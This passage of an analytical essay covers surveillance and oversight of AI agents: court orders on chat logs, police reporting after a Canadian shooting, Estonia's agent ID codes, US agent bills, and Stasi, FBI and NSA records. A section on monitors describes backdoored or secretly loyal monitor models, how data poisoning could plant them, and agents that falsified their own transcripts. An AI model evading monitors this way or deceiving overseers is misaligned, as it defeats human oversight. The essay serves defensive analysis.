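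Removing names only partly protects users, since they describe their jobs, illnesses and families in their own words. The orders show that a party with no role in safety can obtain part of the record once it exists. However, the news organisations were looking for copied articles, and the orders are not evidence that anyone tried to identify a user.

The preservation order did not affect customers with zero-retention agreements because OpenAI had not stored their data. Storing nothing is the surest way to avoid this problem, but it conflicts with monitoring that compares requests over time. A company could reduce the conflict by keeping only the data needed for comparison, such as suspicion scores and vectors, although a court could order it to preserve those too.

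Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the news organisations have also asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting logs and concealing tools that could search its output. If the accusation is right, the company's control over its own records let it hinder the court as well as protect its users.

### Reporting users to the police

In Canada, OpenAI faced the opposite complaint, that it had failed to report something it should have. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then killed herself. About 25 others were injured. OpenAI had banned an account linked to her in June 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported, but had not told the police.

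CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, says automated systems had flagged conversations describing gun violence. Human reviewers then looked at the account. OpenAI confirmed that its staff had considered reporting the account to the police and decided against it, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to BC mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). The company's standard for reporting was an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", as quoted in Geist's *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no credible and imminent planning.

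One account contained enough for OpenAI to flag this user, so the company did not need a global view to notice her. Linking accounts might have helped it enforce the ban, which she got around by using a second account. But OpenAI would still have had to decide when to tell the police.

OpenAI has since lowered its threshold for reporting accounts. The Logic's *OpenAI commits stronger safety protocols* quotes a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, in which Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote that the company would report the same account if it discovered it today. The company also promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Solomon also asked OpenAI to re-examine every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to report it.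 That would apply a newer standard to old conversations, which is possible only if the company has kept them.

British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026. The province asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's national police force, "could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). Its attorney general has also asked for a change to the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, 2026, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat*).

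It's uncertain whether a call to the police eight months before the shooting would have prevented it, since that also depends on how they would have responded. A coroner's inquest will examine the role of AI, as well as how the killer got her weapons, whether public bodies failed and what mental health care was available, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026).

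A lower bar for reporting also affects people who are not planning an attack. Suppose a company reported 1,000 more accounts a year, and five of them belonged to people preparing attacks. The police would have a chance to stop five attacks, and they would also receive reports about 995 other people because of something those people had typed to a chatbot, perhaps while writing fiction or describing a dark mood. Many people would accept that exchange, but fewer would if only one report in 10,000 were a real case.

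Outsiders can't make this calculation unless companies publish how many accounts they flag, how many they report and how often the reports prove justified. When Global News asked OpenAI when it had changed its criteria, the company did not answer. Geist argues for more transparency from AI companies instead of more reporting to the police. Canada's AI safety institute did gain access to OpenAI's protocols in April 2026, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). A public body can read the reporting rules and judge whether they are sensible without reading any user's conversations, but it would need a sample of real decisions to know whether staff follow them.

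### Pressure from the US government

A government can also pressure the company itself. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats this as part of a de facto licensing system, although an executive order that month had described government access to new models as voluntary.

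The episode shows that the department can stop every agent that depends on a model, whichever deployer runs it, by ordering the model's withdrawal. Such an order is different from a demand for conversations, and the episode is no evidence that the department obtained any user data. But a company that has just lost its best products for almost three weeks may be more willing to cooperate with the next request, whatever it concerns.

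Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department earlier in 2026 was more directly about surveillance. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the department on terms that barred their use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. Its officials said that they did not intend to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, and that a supplier should not dictate how the military uses a product.

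Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered in a public statement that the law had not kept up with the technology. He argued that agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can assemble those scattered records into a picture of a person's life. After Anthropic refused to drop its two conditions, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Defense Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

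This dispute concerned Claude as a tool for analysing data that the government already had or could buy, and it does not show that the government sought Anthropic's records of its other customers either. An agency could use such a tool to build a detailed view of people who have never used an AI agent. Anthropic's refusal limited only what the department could do with Claude, and the department could still look for another supplier with fewer conditions.

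### Hidden loyalties in an automated monitor

Nobody can read everything that thousands of agents produce, so overseers use AI models to do most of the reading. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, even though about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and once summarised a malicious and deceptive act without making clear that it was either. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but they could not rule it out.

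Nobody had planted that bias deliberately, but *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) examines what could happen if someone did. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until it meets a trigger, such as a particular phrase, while a model with a secret loyalty works towards someone's goals in many situations without needing a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne think backdoors are feasible today. They think current models are not capable enough to pursue a secret loyalty, but that this may change in the near future.

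Their analysis concerns AI models in general, but a monitor would be an attractive target for a backdoor or a secret loyalty. If the model that scores conversations in Brown and colleagues' clustering system had a backdoor, it could score any conversation containing the trigger as zero. An attacker who knew the trigger could then spread a plan over a hundred accounts without raising the total score that prompts a review. A monitor with a secret loyalty could overlook one faction's agents and flag its opponents' agents more often, while performing well on everyone else's.

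The usual way to plant either would be to poison the data from which the model learns. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor in models of various sizes. They then estimate how much an attacker would need if the developer filtered its data and removed 99.9% of the poison. The documents averaged about 1,150 tokens (words or parts of words), so the attacker would have to supply

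$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}150}{1 - 0.999} \approx 290 \text{ million tokens}$$

For a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, that is about 0.0003% of the data. The estimate assumes that 250 documents would also be enough for a model hundreds of times larger than the largest in the experiment, which had 13 billion parameters. Banerjee and Aarne also say it's unclear whether poisoned public data could create a secret loyalty, which may require more precise control over what the model learns.

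An insider would have that control, since engineers can reach the private data that companies use in the later stages of training. Executives may be harder to stop, because they can often override security rules, present unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review. The most troubling possibility for a company that oversees its own agents is that the person with the most to gain from a monitor's hidden loyalty is also in charge of checking for it.

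Banerjee and Aarne propose four kinds of safeguard. The first is to secure the systems on which a company builds and runs its models. For example, the company can compute a hash (a short fingerprint) of the approved model file and regularly check that the model in use still matches it. It can also require several people to approve any new version and keep logs that no one can alter. A matching hash would show that nobody had swapped the monitor after its approval, but not that the approved version was free of tampering.

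The second safeguard, auditing the training data, addresses that gap by filtering out poisoned data and recording where each part of the data came from. The third is to audit the finished model. Tests of its behaviour are unlikely to expose a backdoor, because the testers would have to guess the trigger. Inspecting the model's internal workings is harder but can often find backdoors that these tests miss.

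The fourth, AI control, assumes that the other three may have failed. It restricts what a model can do and watches for bad behaviour while the model runs. If the suspect model is the monitor, something else has to watch it. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that a government could buy models from several developers and use them to check one another's work. Two monitors from different companies would be harder to corrupt than one, although both might have been trained on the same poisoned web pages. This would also let the second company see the first one's records.

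Banerjee and Aarne consider all four approaches still underdeveloped, and some would concentrate power. They suggest dividing knowledge of the data filters among separate teams so that no single insider understands the whole system, but acknowledge that this gives more power to the few people who do. They also want US intelligence agencies to test AI companies' defences by attacking them. These tests might expose a corrupted monitor that the company had missed or chosen to ignore. They would also show the agencies where the defences are weakest, so someone outside both the agencies and the company would need to supervise them.

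## Government registers that tie agents to people

Estonia's government wants to let people register an official code for an AI agent that acts in their name. Estonian residents already have a personal identification code, and with an electronic ID they can file taxes, sign contracts and read their medical records online. The agent code would extend this system to software. It would also create a list that no AI company has, linking agents to people regardless of whose model the agents run on.

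### From digital identities to one code per person

Estonian Prime Minister Kristen Michal approved the idea of ID codes for AI agents on 16 June 2026 at a meeting of Eesti.ai, an advisory board he had set up, according to ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026). The Estonian Government promised "AI ID codes" for agents acting on behalf of people, companies or organisations in its official announcement, *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026).

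The government's main argument was that agents get more access than they need. Someone who wants an agent to prepare a tax return may have to let it log in as them, and the same login may also let it open their health records and sign contracts. Under the June plan, the owner could instead limit an agent to viewing data, preparing a document, drafting a payment or spending up to a set amount. ComplexDiscovery's *Estonia aims to be first to give AI agents official digital IDs* contrasts these permissions with "a borrowed copy of their owner's full access". The owner could also cancel a permission without replacing their own ID. The argument is strong, and it doesn't depend on anyone watching the agent. If a fraudster tricks an agent that can only draft payments, the money stays in the account until the owner approves the transfer.

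The draft law that followed in the autumn was more modest. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that the initial plan let both individuals and companies register agents, and let each person register several. Under the narrowed plan, only individuals can register agents at first, with a limit of one each, and the government will assess how the system works before going further. In June, the government had announced digital identities for agents, but Liina Vahtras, the economy minister, said that the codes would not give agents identities of their own and would instead help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name.

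The Russian-language Estonian business paper Деловые ведомости reports in *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026) that other public bodies had 12 days to respond to the draft. The State Chancellery was the only government body to approve it by the deadline, and no ministry did. The article also reports criticism from practitioners, state bodies and lawyers.

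The cabinet nevertheless approved the bill on 12 November. *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that it would amend the Public Information Act. Supporters call it a bold step and critics call it a PR stunt, according to Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026). In mid-November the bill still needed a vote in parliament to become law, and the current parliament has little time to pass it before the general election due in March 2027.

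### What happens when a registered agent acts

The register would link agent codes to people. Suppose Mari registers a code and her agent gives it when it contacts an online service. The service can then tell that software is acting, and an authority can look up the code in the shared register to find out that the software is acting for Mari. Daily Baltic describes the lookup as something for authorities. Letting banks and shops use it too would be a much bigger step, because a shop usually needs to know only that the agent is allowed to buy something, and it could learn that without Mari's name.

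The code by itself does not limit what the agent does. The permissions promised in June require a second system in which each service checks what the owner has allowed. Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA) is working on that system in a separate project, Reason Reserve. RIA's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* explains that the identity initiative covers how a person or business gives an agent authority, while Reason Reserve covers how a public institution verifies that authority and keeps the agent's actions traceable.

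One code per person also fits poorly with how some people use agents. On Moltbook, the social network for agents, researchers identified 17,000 owners, who had an average of about 88 agents each. An Estonian owner with 88 agents would have to choose one to register or, if the rules allowed it, run them all under the same code. A shared code would still identify the owner, but not which agent had caused a problem.

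### The objections from Cybernetica and others

The most detailed criticism came from Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital state. In 11 pages of comments, it called the draft incomplete, contradictory and inadequately prepared, said adopting it as written could be dangerous, and advised ministries not to approve it.

Arne Ansper, Cybernetica's development manager, told the broadcaster ERR that registering an agent would not make it secure. The agent would also need strong authentication and a way to sign, comparable to an Estonian ID card or its mobile equivalents, Mobile-ID and Smart-ID.

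A code alone isn't enough to prove identity. The chip in Mari's ID card contains a private key, a secret number that never leaves the card. When she logs in to a service, it sends a new random number. She enters her PIN, the chip signs the number with the private key, and the service checks the signature against a public key that anyone may know. A thief who learns Mari's personal code still can't produce the signature. If an agent proved its identity only by stating its code, anyone who had seen the code could copy it, and investigators using the register would trace the thief's actions to Mari.

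Giving the agent its own key would solve that problem but could weaken security. The card's security relies partly on a person typing a PIN, and an agent that works overnight must be able to sign without one. Someone who broke into the computer running the agent might then be able to sign too. Ansper warned that overall security could fall if an agent were less secure than its owner and the owner gave it broad authority. The government's narrow permissions would reduce the damage, so the bill's safety depends heavily on them, but the code doesn't supply them.

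Vahtras's point that the codes would not give agents their own identities may reassure people who worry about treating software as a legal person. It doesn't answer Ansper's objection, because a service would still need to know that the right agent was using the code. According to Деловые ведомости, the bill's stated purpose is to distinguish a person's actions from an agent's and to ensure that the agent's actions are safe, controllable and tied to a specific person. A register can help tie actions to a person, but other measures are needed to make them safe and controllable.

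An Estonian working group argues that an AI agent's limits belong in the systems that receive its actions, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Kratt Nation paper puts the AI agent's leash in the receiving system*. The tax office, for example, would refuse a request that went beyond the owner's permission, even if the agent had malfunctioned or been hijacked. The office wouldn't need to trust the company that made the agent or see what the agent did at a bank.

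ComplexDiscovery also reports that Estonia's data protection regulator has questioned what an entry in the register could prove. Suppose Mari's agent buys a €900 flight and Mari says she never wanted it. The entry would show that the code is hers, but not whether she asked for the flight, the agent misunderstood her or someone else used the code. Teige similarly says the proposal raises a harder question about who authorised an action. Answering that question would require a record of what Mari told the agent and what the agent then did, which would reveal far more than a list of codes.

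### An identity register and an activity record

An identity register links a code to a person, while an activity record shows what a person or agent did. A government can build a register without building activity records, but if many services store the same code, their separate activity records become much easier to combine.

Suppose Mari's agent uses the same code to book a clinic appointment, request a tax form and buy a train ticket. Someone who obtained only the register would learn that Mari has an agent. The three services' logs would show, through the shared code, that the same person had done all three things, but not who it was. Someone with both the register and the logs could tell that it was Mari.

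Estonian public services already use personal codes, so the agent code would add fairly little to what officials could piece together about a person's dealings with the state. It could add much more on the private internet, where people can compare flights or read about an illness without giving their names. If websites began to request agent codes, a person who used an agent to do the same would leave a record traceable to them.

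Gizmodo's *Estonia Is Giving AI Agents 'Personal Identification Codes'* says that Estonia hopes to track what agents do across the internet. A register of codes could not do this alone. But Michal asked in June for "limited, controllable, and auditable authorizations", and auditing requires somebody to keep a record of what agents have done. No single party starts with a global view if each service keeps its own records, as the working group's approach would allow. But if services had to send their records to the state, the state would have a global view and could use the register as its index.

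The government could make linking harder by giving Mari's agent a different code for each service. Austria does something similar for people, giving each person a separate identifier for each sector of government, such as tax or health, so one office can't simply match its files with another's. The clinic, the tax office and the railway would hold three codes that looked unrelated, and only the body that issued the codes could connect them. This would protect Mari but make distributed harm harder to detect. If an agent spread a fraud across the three services, none of them could discover the connection without the issuer's help.

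### Three proposals in the United States

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has drafted the AI AGENT Act, short for the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act. It would create a federal registry of trusted AI agents and make agents behave like fiduciaries, who must put their clients' interests first, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. Sabin (2026) reports in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* that the Federal Trade Commission would set up independent bodies to vet the companies that sell agents and assess their security. Warner's registry focuses more on whether an agent should be trusted than on whose agent it is, which is the central question in Estonia.

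Sabin's article mainly covers the Stop Rogue AI Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced in September 2026. The bill would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) a year to write standards for organisations that use agents. These would cover how to verify what agents do and keep tamper-proof logs of their actions. Organisations would also maintain a continuous, machine-readable inventory of all their agents. Gottheimer said the aim is to help companies find the agents on their networks and "know exactly who's behind them".

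One common way to protect a log is to chain its entries together with hashes, the short fingerprints that companies can also use to check a model file. The fingerprint stored with entry number $i$ is

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is the new entry, $h_{i-1}$ is the previous fingerprint, the two bars join them together, and $H$ is the function that turns the result into a fingerprint. If someone changes entry 10, its fingerprint changes, and so does every later one. A person who controlled the whole log could recalculate them all, so an outsider needs a copy of the latest fingerprint to check the log for changes, which they can do without reading it. But chaining can't reveal an entry that was false from the start, and some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack had learned to falsify their own transcripts.

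The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would help ensure that civilian federal agencies apply them. The bill's supporters include Palo Alto Networks, GoDaddy and Infoblox, which sell security or internet infrastructure services and might gain business from the standards.

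The third proposal came in remarks by Doug Cossa, chief information officer for the US intelligence community, who called in August 2026 for a "common identity system" covering AI agents. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that he was responding to a conflict between how agencies use agents and "zero trust", a security approach in which a system doesn't automatically trust users and devices and gives them as little access as possible. Agencies are now giving agents everything they need to work independently. Cossa said the government has no unified way to establish an agent's identity across agencies, and that his office planned to start testing tools in the autumn. His remarks concern agents that handle the government's own data, and they are not evidence of a plan to register the public's agents.

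| Proposal | What it would record | Who would hold the record | Identity or activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia's agent code | A code and the person it belongs to | The state, in a shared register | Identity, though services that store the code could link activity |
| Warner's draft | Which agents count as trusted | A federal registry | Identity and trusted status |
| Gottheimer and Lawler's bill | An inventory of agents and logs of their actions | Each organisation that uses agents | Both |
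| Cossa's call | An identity for each agent working in government systems | Intelligence agencies, through a common service | Identity, as a basis for deciding access |

Gottheimer and Lawler's bill would record the most, but it might concentrate less power than a central register because each organisation would keep its own logs. That would change if the government required organisations to hand over their logs. Keeping the logs separate would also make the bill weak against distributed harm.

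None of the three is mainly about stopping agents. A separate bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to slow or shut down models it considers too dangerous. Sabin noted that, as of early September, AI bills had not made much progress in Congress during the session.

### When services turn away unapproved agents

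Estonia's bill would let people register a code for their agents. Because registration would be voluntary, a fraudster could decline, so the register would mostly help with mistakes by honest people's agents. It would do more against deliberate harm if services refused agents without a code, and they might do this even if no law required it. A bank that had lost money to fraudulent agents would have good reason to turn away unregistered ones. If most banks did the same, registration would be compulsory in practice for anyone who wanted an agent to pay bills.

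The first to be shut out might be people the government didn't mean to exclude. Companies can't register agents in the first phase of the Estonian scheme, so a service that required a code would have to refuse a small firm's bookkeeping agent or make an exception for it. Foreign customers might have the same problem.

Exclusion is a greater danger when approval depends on who made the agent. Chan and colleagues' warning about capture concerned the certified deployers, but the certifier would gain power too. If most services relied on one list of approved providers, removing a provider would cut off all its users from those services. A government that could influence the list would have a less visible tool than the export controls the US Commerce Department used against Anthropic.

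Warner's draft could help or hurt small developers. He says consumers "deserve a real choice in the marketplace", and the bill's full name refers to access and nondiscrimination. If large platforms had to admit every agent on the registry, small developers could reach customers whom the platforms might otherwise keep to themselves. But if registration were expensive, the registry would favour the largest companies. A $100,000 review would cost 10 cents per user for a company with a million users and $100 per user for one with a thousand. Someone who downloads a model and runs it at home has no vendor to go through the review.

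Chan and colleagues suggest making certification free, on the model of Let's Encrypt, a US non-profit that issues the certificates browsers use to connect securely to websites. Browsers warn people away from sites without a valid certificate, so issuers could easily have become gatekeepers, and many site owners used to have to pay them. Let's Encrypt made the process free and automatic. The site's operator runs a program that places a code at a particular address on the site, and Let's Encrypt checks for the code before issuing the certificate. No employee decides whether the site deserves one, and public logs of certificates let outsiders check the issuer.

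The model suits certificates of ownership better than certificates of safety. A computer can quickly check that an agent holds a particular key, much as it checks that someone controls a website. Assessing whether an agent is safe takes judgement, time and money. A free service could certify that an agent belongs to the holder of a key, and perhaps that this person can be traced if something goes wrong, and leave safety assessments to others. If banks also demanded proof of safety, somebody would still have to pay for the tests and decide which agents had passed. Even a free certifier must obey the law where it operates, so several in different countries would offer more protection than one.

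Their other remedy is to require certification only for high-risk services. A bank could insist on it before an agent moved money, while a library, a newspaper or a price-comparison site stayed open to every agent. Losing certification would be a serious inconvenience, but it wouldn't shut a person's agent out of most of the internet. However, the overseer would have a narrower view of distributed harm. In Krook's hypothetical terrorist plot, the fertiliser seller might count as high-risk and ask whose agent was ordering, but the storage company and the shops selling the backpack and event tickets probably wouldn't.

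## State surveillance in East Germany and the United States

Governments kept central records of what people did long before AI agents existed. Outsiders eventually got a close look at two of them, those of East Germany's secret police and the US National Security Agency (NSA). The two states were very different, but both cases give some idea of how much a central record catches and how it affects the people in it.

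### The Stasi's staff, informers and files

The Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, called itself the "Shield and Sword of the Party", and its job was to keep East Germany's communists in power. According to the Stasi Records Archive, it inspected mail, eavesdropped on critics, secretly broke into their homes and "disrupted" opposition groups. Its purpose from the start was to act against the public, so no one had to capture it to use it that way.

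By the late 1980s, the Stasi had about 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 informers in a country of 16.4 million people. There was one full-time employee for every 180 residents, or one employee or informer for every 59. The number of informers is an estimate. *Citizen Spies* (2008), by the German broadcaster DW, reported that a historian had raised it from 174,000 that year. Most informers had ordinary jobs and reported on their friends, neighbours and colleagues.

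Their reports ended up on paper. The Stasi Records Archive's *About the Archives* counts 111 kilometres of surviving records, including about 12 kilometres of index cards from some 5,700 separate card indexes. Linking two pieces of information in the files could mean sending someone to look through drawers.

The Stasi's surveillance did not keep the party in power, so a detailed view of a society evidently doesn't guarantee control over it. Civil-rights activists occupied the Stasi's office in Erfurt on 4 December 1989, and on 15 January 1990 a crowd stormed its Berlin headquarters. By then, Stasi staff had destroyed large numbers of files, especially those on foreign espionage.

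### How spying affected trust and income

Comparing places that had many informers with places that had few could give a misleading measure of the harm they caused. The Stasi may have recruited more informers where it expected trouble, and those places might have fared differently even without the informers.

Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, got round this problem by using how the Stasi was organised. East Germany had 15 districts, each containing many counties. The Stasi's district offices chose their own surveillance strategies, while the central government made nearly all other important decisions. Two neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border could therefore have similar farms, factories and schools but quite different numbers of informers.

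Lichter and his co-authors compared counties across these borders. They combined this with an instrumental variables method to try to isolate the differences in spying that came from the Stasi's administrative structure. The method should reduce the influence of counties that had many informers because of their own troubles.

They found that more informers per resident lowered trust in other people and in institutions after reunification. It also lowered incomes and self-employment and raised unemployment. IZA's *The Long Shadow of Stasi Spying* describes an earlier version of the study, which estimated that electoral turnout would have been 1.8 percentage points higher without any spying. That version also found fewer patents per person in counties with more spying. One possible explanation is that it's hard to run a business if people don't trust their customers and trading partners.

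The border comparison makes this much stronger evidence than a simple correlation, but the study measures informers rather than files. East Germans had good reason to wonder whether a colleague was reporting to the Stasi. Someone whose AI agent is under surveillance has less reason to suspect their colleagues, so the damage to trust between people might be smaller. The loss of trust in institutions seems more likely to carry over to the surveillance of AI agents.

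### The FBI's political files

The FBI also used its files for political purposes, though the United States had no equivalent of the Stasi. In 1975 and 1976, a Senate committee led by Frank Church investigated US intelligence agencies. The Church Committee reported that FBI headquarters had more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files and had opened 65,000 of them in 1972 alone. The FBI had also once kept a list of at least 26,000 people to round up in a national emergency.

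Presidents of both parties used the FBI against their opponents. Lyndon Johnson asked it for "name checks" on his critics and on the staff of Barry Goldwater, his rival in the 1964 election. The FBI spent more than 25 years investigating the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, for communist links, even though an early report found that the group tended to avoid communists. Agents hid microphones in Martin Luther King's hotel rooms. The bureau then sent him a recording with an anonymous note, which he understood as a suggestion that he kill himself.

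Some of these investigations began with a real concern about spies or violence and then spread. Tom Charles Huston, a former White House aide who had drafted a plan for wider domestic surveillance, told the committee that the risk was moving "from the kid with a bomb to the kid with a picket sign", and then to the kid with the wrong bumper sticker.

The FBI's own records provided much of the evidence against it. In 1971 burglars took files from an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent copies to newspapers, which helped expose the bureau's secret campaigns against political groups. Congress responded to the wider abuses in 1978 by creating the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose judges had to approve national security wiretaps in the United States. In 2006 the court approved a programme that collected the phone records of most Americans.

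### How the NSA searched phone records

The NSA, which intercepts communications for the US government, began collecting phone records in bulk after the attacks of 11 September 2001, at first on the president's authority alone. The public learned about the programme in June 2013 from documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked. The fullest official account is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014). The board, an independent agency within the executive branch, had access to classified documents.

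About every 90 days, the surveillance court ordered certain phone companies to keep supplying records. Each day the companies sent the NSA details of nearly all their customers' calls, including both phone numbers, the time and the duration. The records did not include names, what people said or the location of mobile phones. The NSA kept the records for up to five years in a single database, so it could follow a chain of calls from one company's network to another's, which no company could do alone.

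Analysts were not allowed to browse the database. They had to start each search from a "seed", usually a phone number, and one of 22 officials first had to find a reasonable suspicion that it was associated with a particular terrorist organisation. The software then looked for every number that had been in contact with the seed, every number in contact with those, and every number in contact with those in turn. The NSA called each step a hop. If every number has 100 new contacts, three hops reach

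$$100 + 100^2 + 100^3 = 1{,}010{,}100 \text{ numbers}$$

In practice, a person's friends often know one another, so their contacts overlap and many searches would find fewer numbers. But a single busy takeaway restaurant could add thousands of strangers, although NSA technicians removed some high-volume numbers. Assuming 75 new contacts per number, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board still calculated that one search would return more than 420,000 numbers.

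Nearly all of them come from the last hop. Stopping after two hops would reduce the total in the first example to 10,100, about 1% of the original. All five board members recommended this change, including the two who wanted to keep the programme.

From 2012, the court also let the NSA run searches automatically for every approved seed and put the results in a second database, the "corporate store". Analysts could search this database without any suspicion about the number they were looking up, and could combine its contents with other intelligence. The five-year limit did not apply, and the court did not require a log of these searches, though other NSA rules may have. The board estimated that with about 300 seeds a year, the corporate store would contain records involving more than 120 million phone numbers. A rule that protected people well in the main database therefore gave much less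 protection to anyone within three hops of a suspect.

### What the phone records caught

After Snowden's leak, intelligence officials compiled 54 "success stories" from the phone-records programme and another programme that collected the content of foreigners' communications. The board examined the twelve that involved phone records and sorted them by what the records had contributed, putting some cases in more than one category.

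| Contribution of the phone records | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ruling out a US link to a foreign suspect or plot | 5 |
| Adding or confirming details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Helping to sort leads quickly in an urgent investigation | 4 |
| Identifying an unknown suspect | 1, arguably |
| Discovering that a known suspect had entered the US | 0 |
| Discovering a plot | 0 |
| Disrupting a plot | 0 |

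The one newly identified suspect was Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego man who had sent money to al-Shabaab, a Somali terrorist group. *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (Ball, 2026) puts the donation at $8,500. The FBI had investigated Moalin before, and his phone number was already linked to other open investigations. The tip also came from monitoring a single number in Somalia, so the board doubted that the NSA had needed everyone's records to find him. In 2020 a federal appeals court ruled that the programme had been illegal, but upheld his and his co-defendants' convictions.

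Officials often cited the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway, but the NSA had discovered it by monitoring the emails of an al-Qaeda courier. The phone records later supplied the number of an accomplice the FBI already knew about.

Supporters also argued that the programme could have prevented the attacks of 11 September. One of the hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar, had phoned an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego in early 2000. The NSA was listening to the calls but didn't know they came from the United States. The board replied that the NSA knew the safe house's number, so the government could have asked phone companies who was calling it. The CIA also knew that Mihdhar had a US visa but hadn't told the FBI. Like OpenAI before the break-in at Hugging Face, the government had important information but failed to connect it. It could have done so by sharing what it knew about one suspect,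 without collecting records on the whole country.

### The case for keeping the programme

Rachel Brand, one of the board's two dissenting members, wrote that there is "no easy way to calculate the value of this program". She thought its main benefit was immediate access to the records in an emergency, and that such an emergency might not have happened yet. Some officials compared the program to fire insurance, which is worth having even if the house never burns down.

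A lack of successes is weak evidence against the programme when the attacks it could prevent are rare. If it would prevent one attack every ten years on average, at random times, there would still be about a 50% chance of it preventing none in seven years, which is roughly how long it had operated under court orders. A programme that prevented a major attack once a decade might well be worth its financial cost.

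But the board also had evidence of plots the programme had missed. The programme gave no advance notice of the subway plot, the attempt to blow up an airliner on Christmas Day 2009, or the attempted car bombing in Times Square in 2010. Three misses can't prove that the programme would never work, but they give some reason to doubt it, and the argument from insurance needs some evidence that it would work.

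Deterrence is even harder to measure, since there is no record of the attacks that people decided against. But the programme can't have deterred many people before June 2013, because its existence was secret. After that, a terrorist who stopped using the phone might have found it harder to organise an attack, but would also have left fewer records for the NSA to find.

The other dissenter, Elisebeth Collins Cook, objected to how the board had weighed the harm to privacy. She wrote that people saw less than 0.0001% of the information collected, and that storing a record is different from reading it. She also thought ruling out false leads was valuable and could spare innocent people from investigation. Her distinction between storing and reading is reasonable, but it depends on future officials following the same rules. The majority worried about what those officials might do with five years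 of records if they did not.

### Leaving the records with phone companies

Congress ended bulk collection with the USA Freedom Act of 2015. The phone companies now kept the records. The NSA needed the surveillance court's approval for a particular seed before it could ask the companies for call records within two hops of it. Brand had opposed moving the data to the companies because they might delete records that the NSA needed, and because a law that forced them to keep everything could make the data available for many other purposes. The 2015 law did not include that requirement.

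The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that the NSA still received 151 million records in 2016 and 534 million in 2017, and calls this increase the opposite of what the reform intended. That comparison is a little unfair, because both figures come from after the reform, and the old programme had taken nearly everything. The figures also count records, including duplicates, rather than people. But the government reported only 40 targets in 2017, or about 13 million records per target.

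In 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting all the records it had collected under the new law, because phone companies had sent it some records it had no right to receive and it couldn't reliably separate them from the rest. It stopped using the programme early the next year.

A later study by the oversight board, declassified in 2020, found that the successor programme had cost about $100 million over four years and produced 15 intelligence reports. Two of the reports contained information the FBI did not already have, and one of those two led to an investigation.

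The old programme had caught so little that moving the records probably did not reduce safety much. Pooling can still help with monitoring AI agents. It helped Brown and colleagues' clustering monitor, and an agent's records contain far more information than a phone bill. But officials had cited twelve successes, and it took an outside body with access to classified files to find out how little the phone records had contributed to them. AI companies' published accounts of what their monitors have caught need the same kind of outside check.

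### Misuse by staff

The board found no evidence that anyone had deliberately abused the phone records, but the NSA did break the rules. From 2006 to early 2009, it compared each day's incoming records with an "alert list" that included thousands of numbers nobody had approved as seeds. Judge Reggie Walton of the surveillance court concluded that the agency had violated the privacy rules so often that they had never really worked. For about six months, he made the NSA get the court's permission for each search.

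Brand pointed out that the government had reported these violations itself, before any leak, and then corrected them. That is to its credit, but the court had relied on a wrong description of the programme for almost three years and had no independent way to discover the error.

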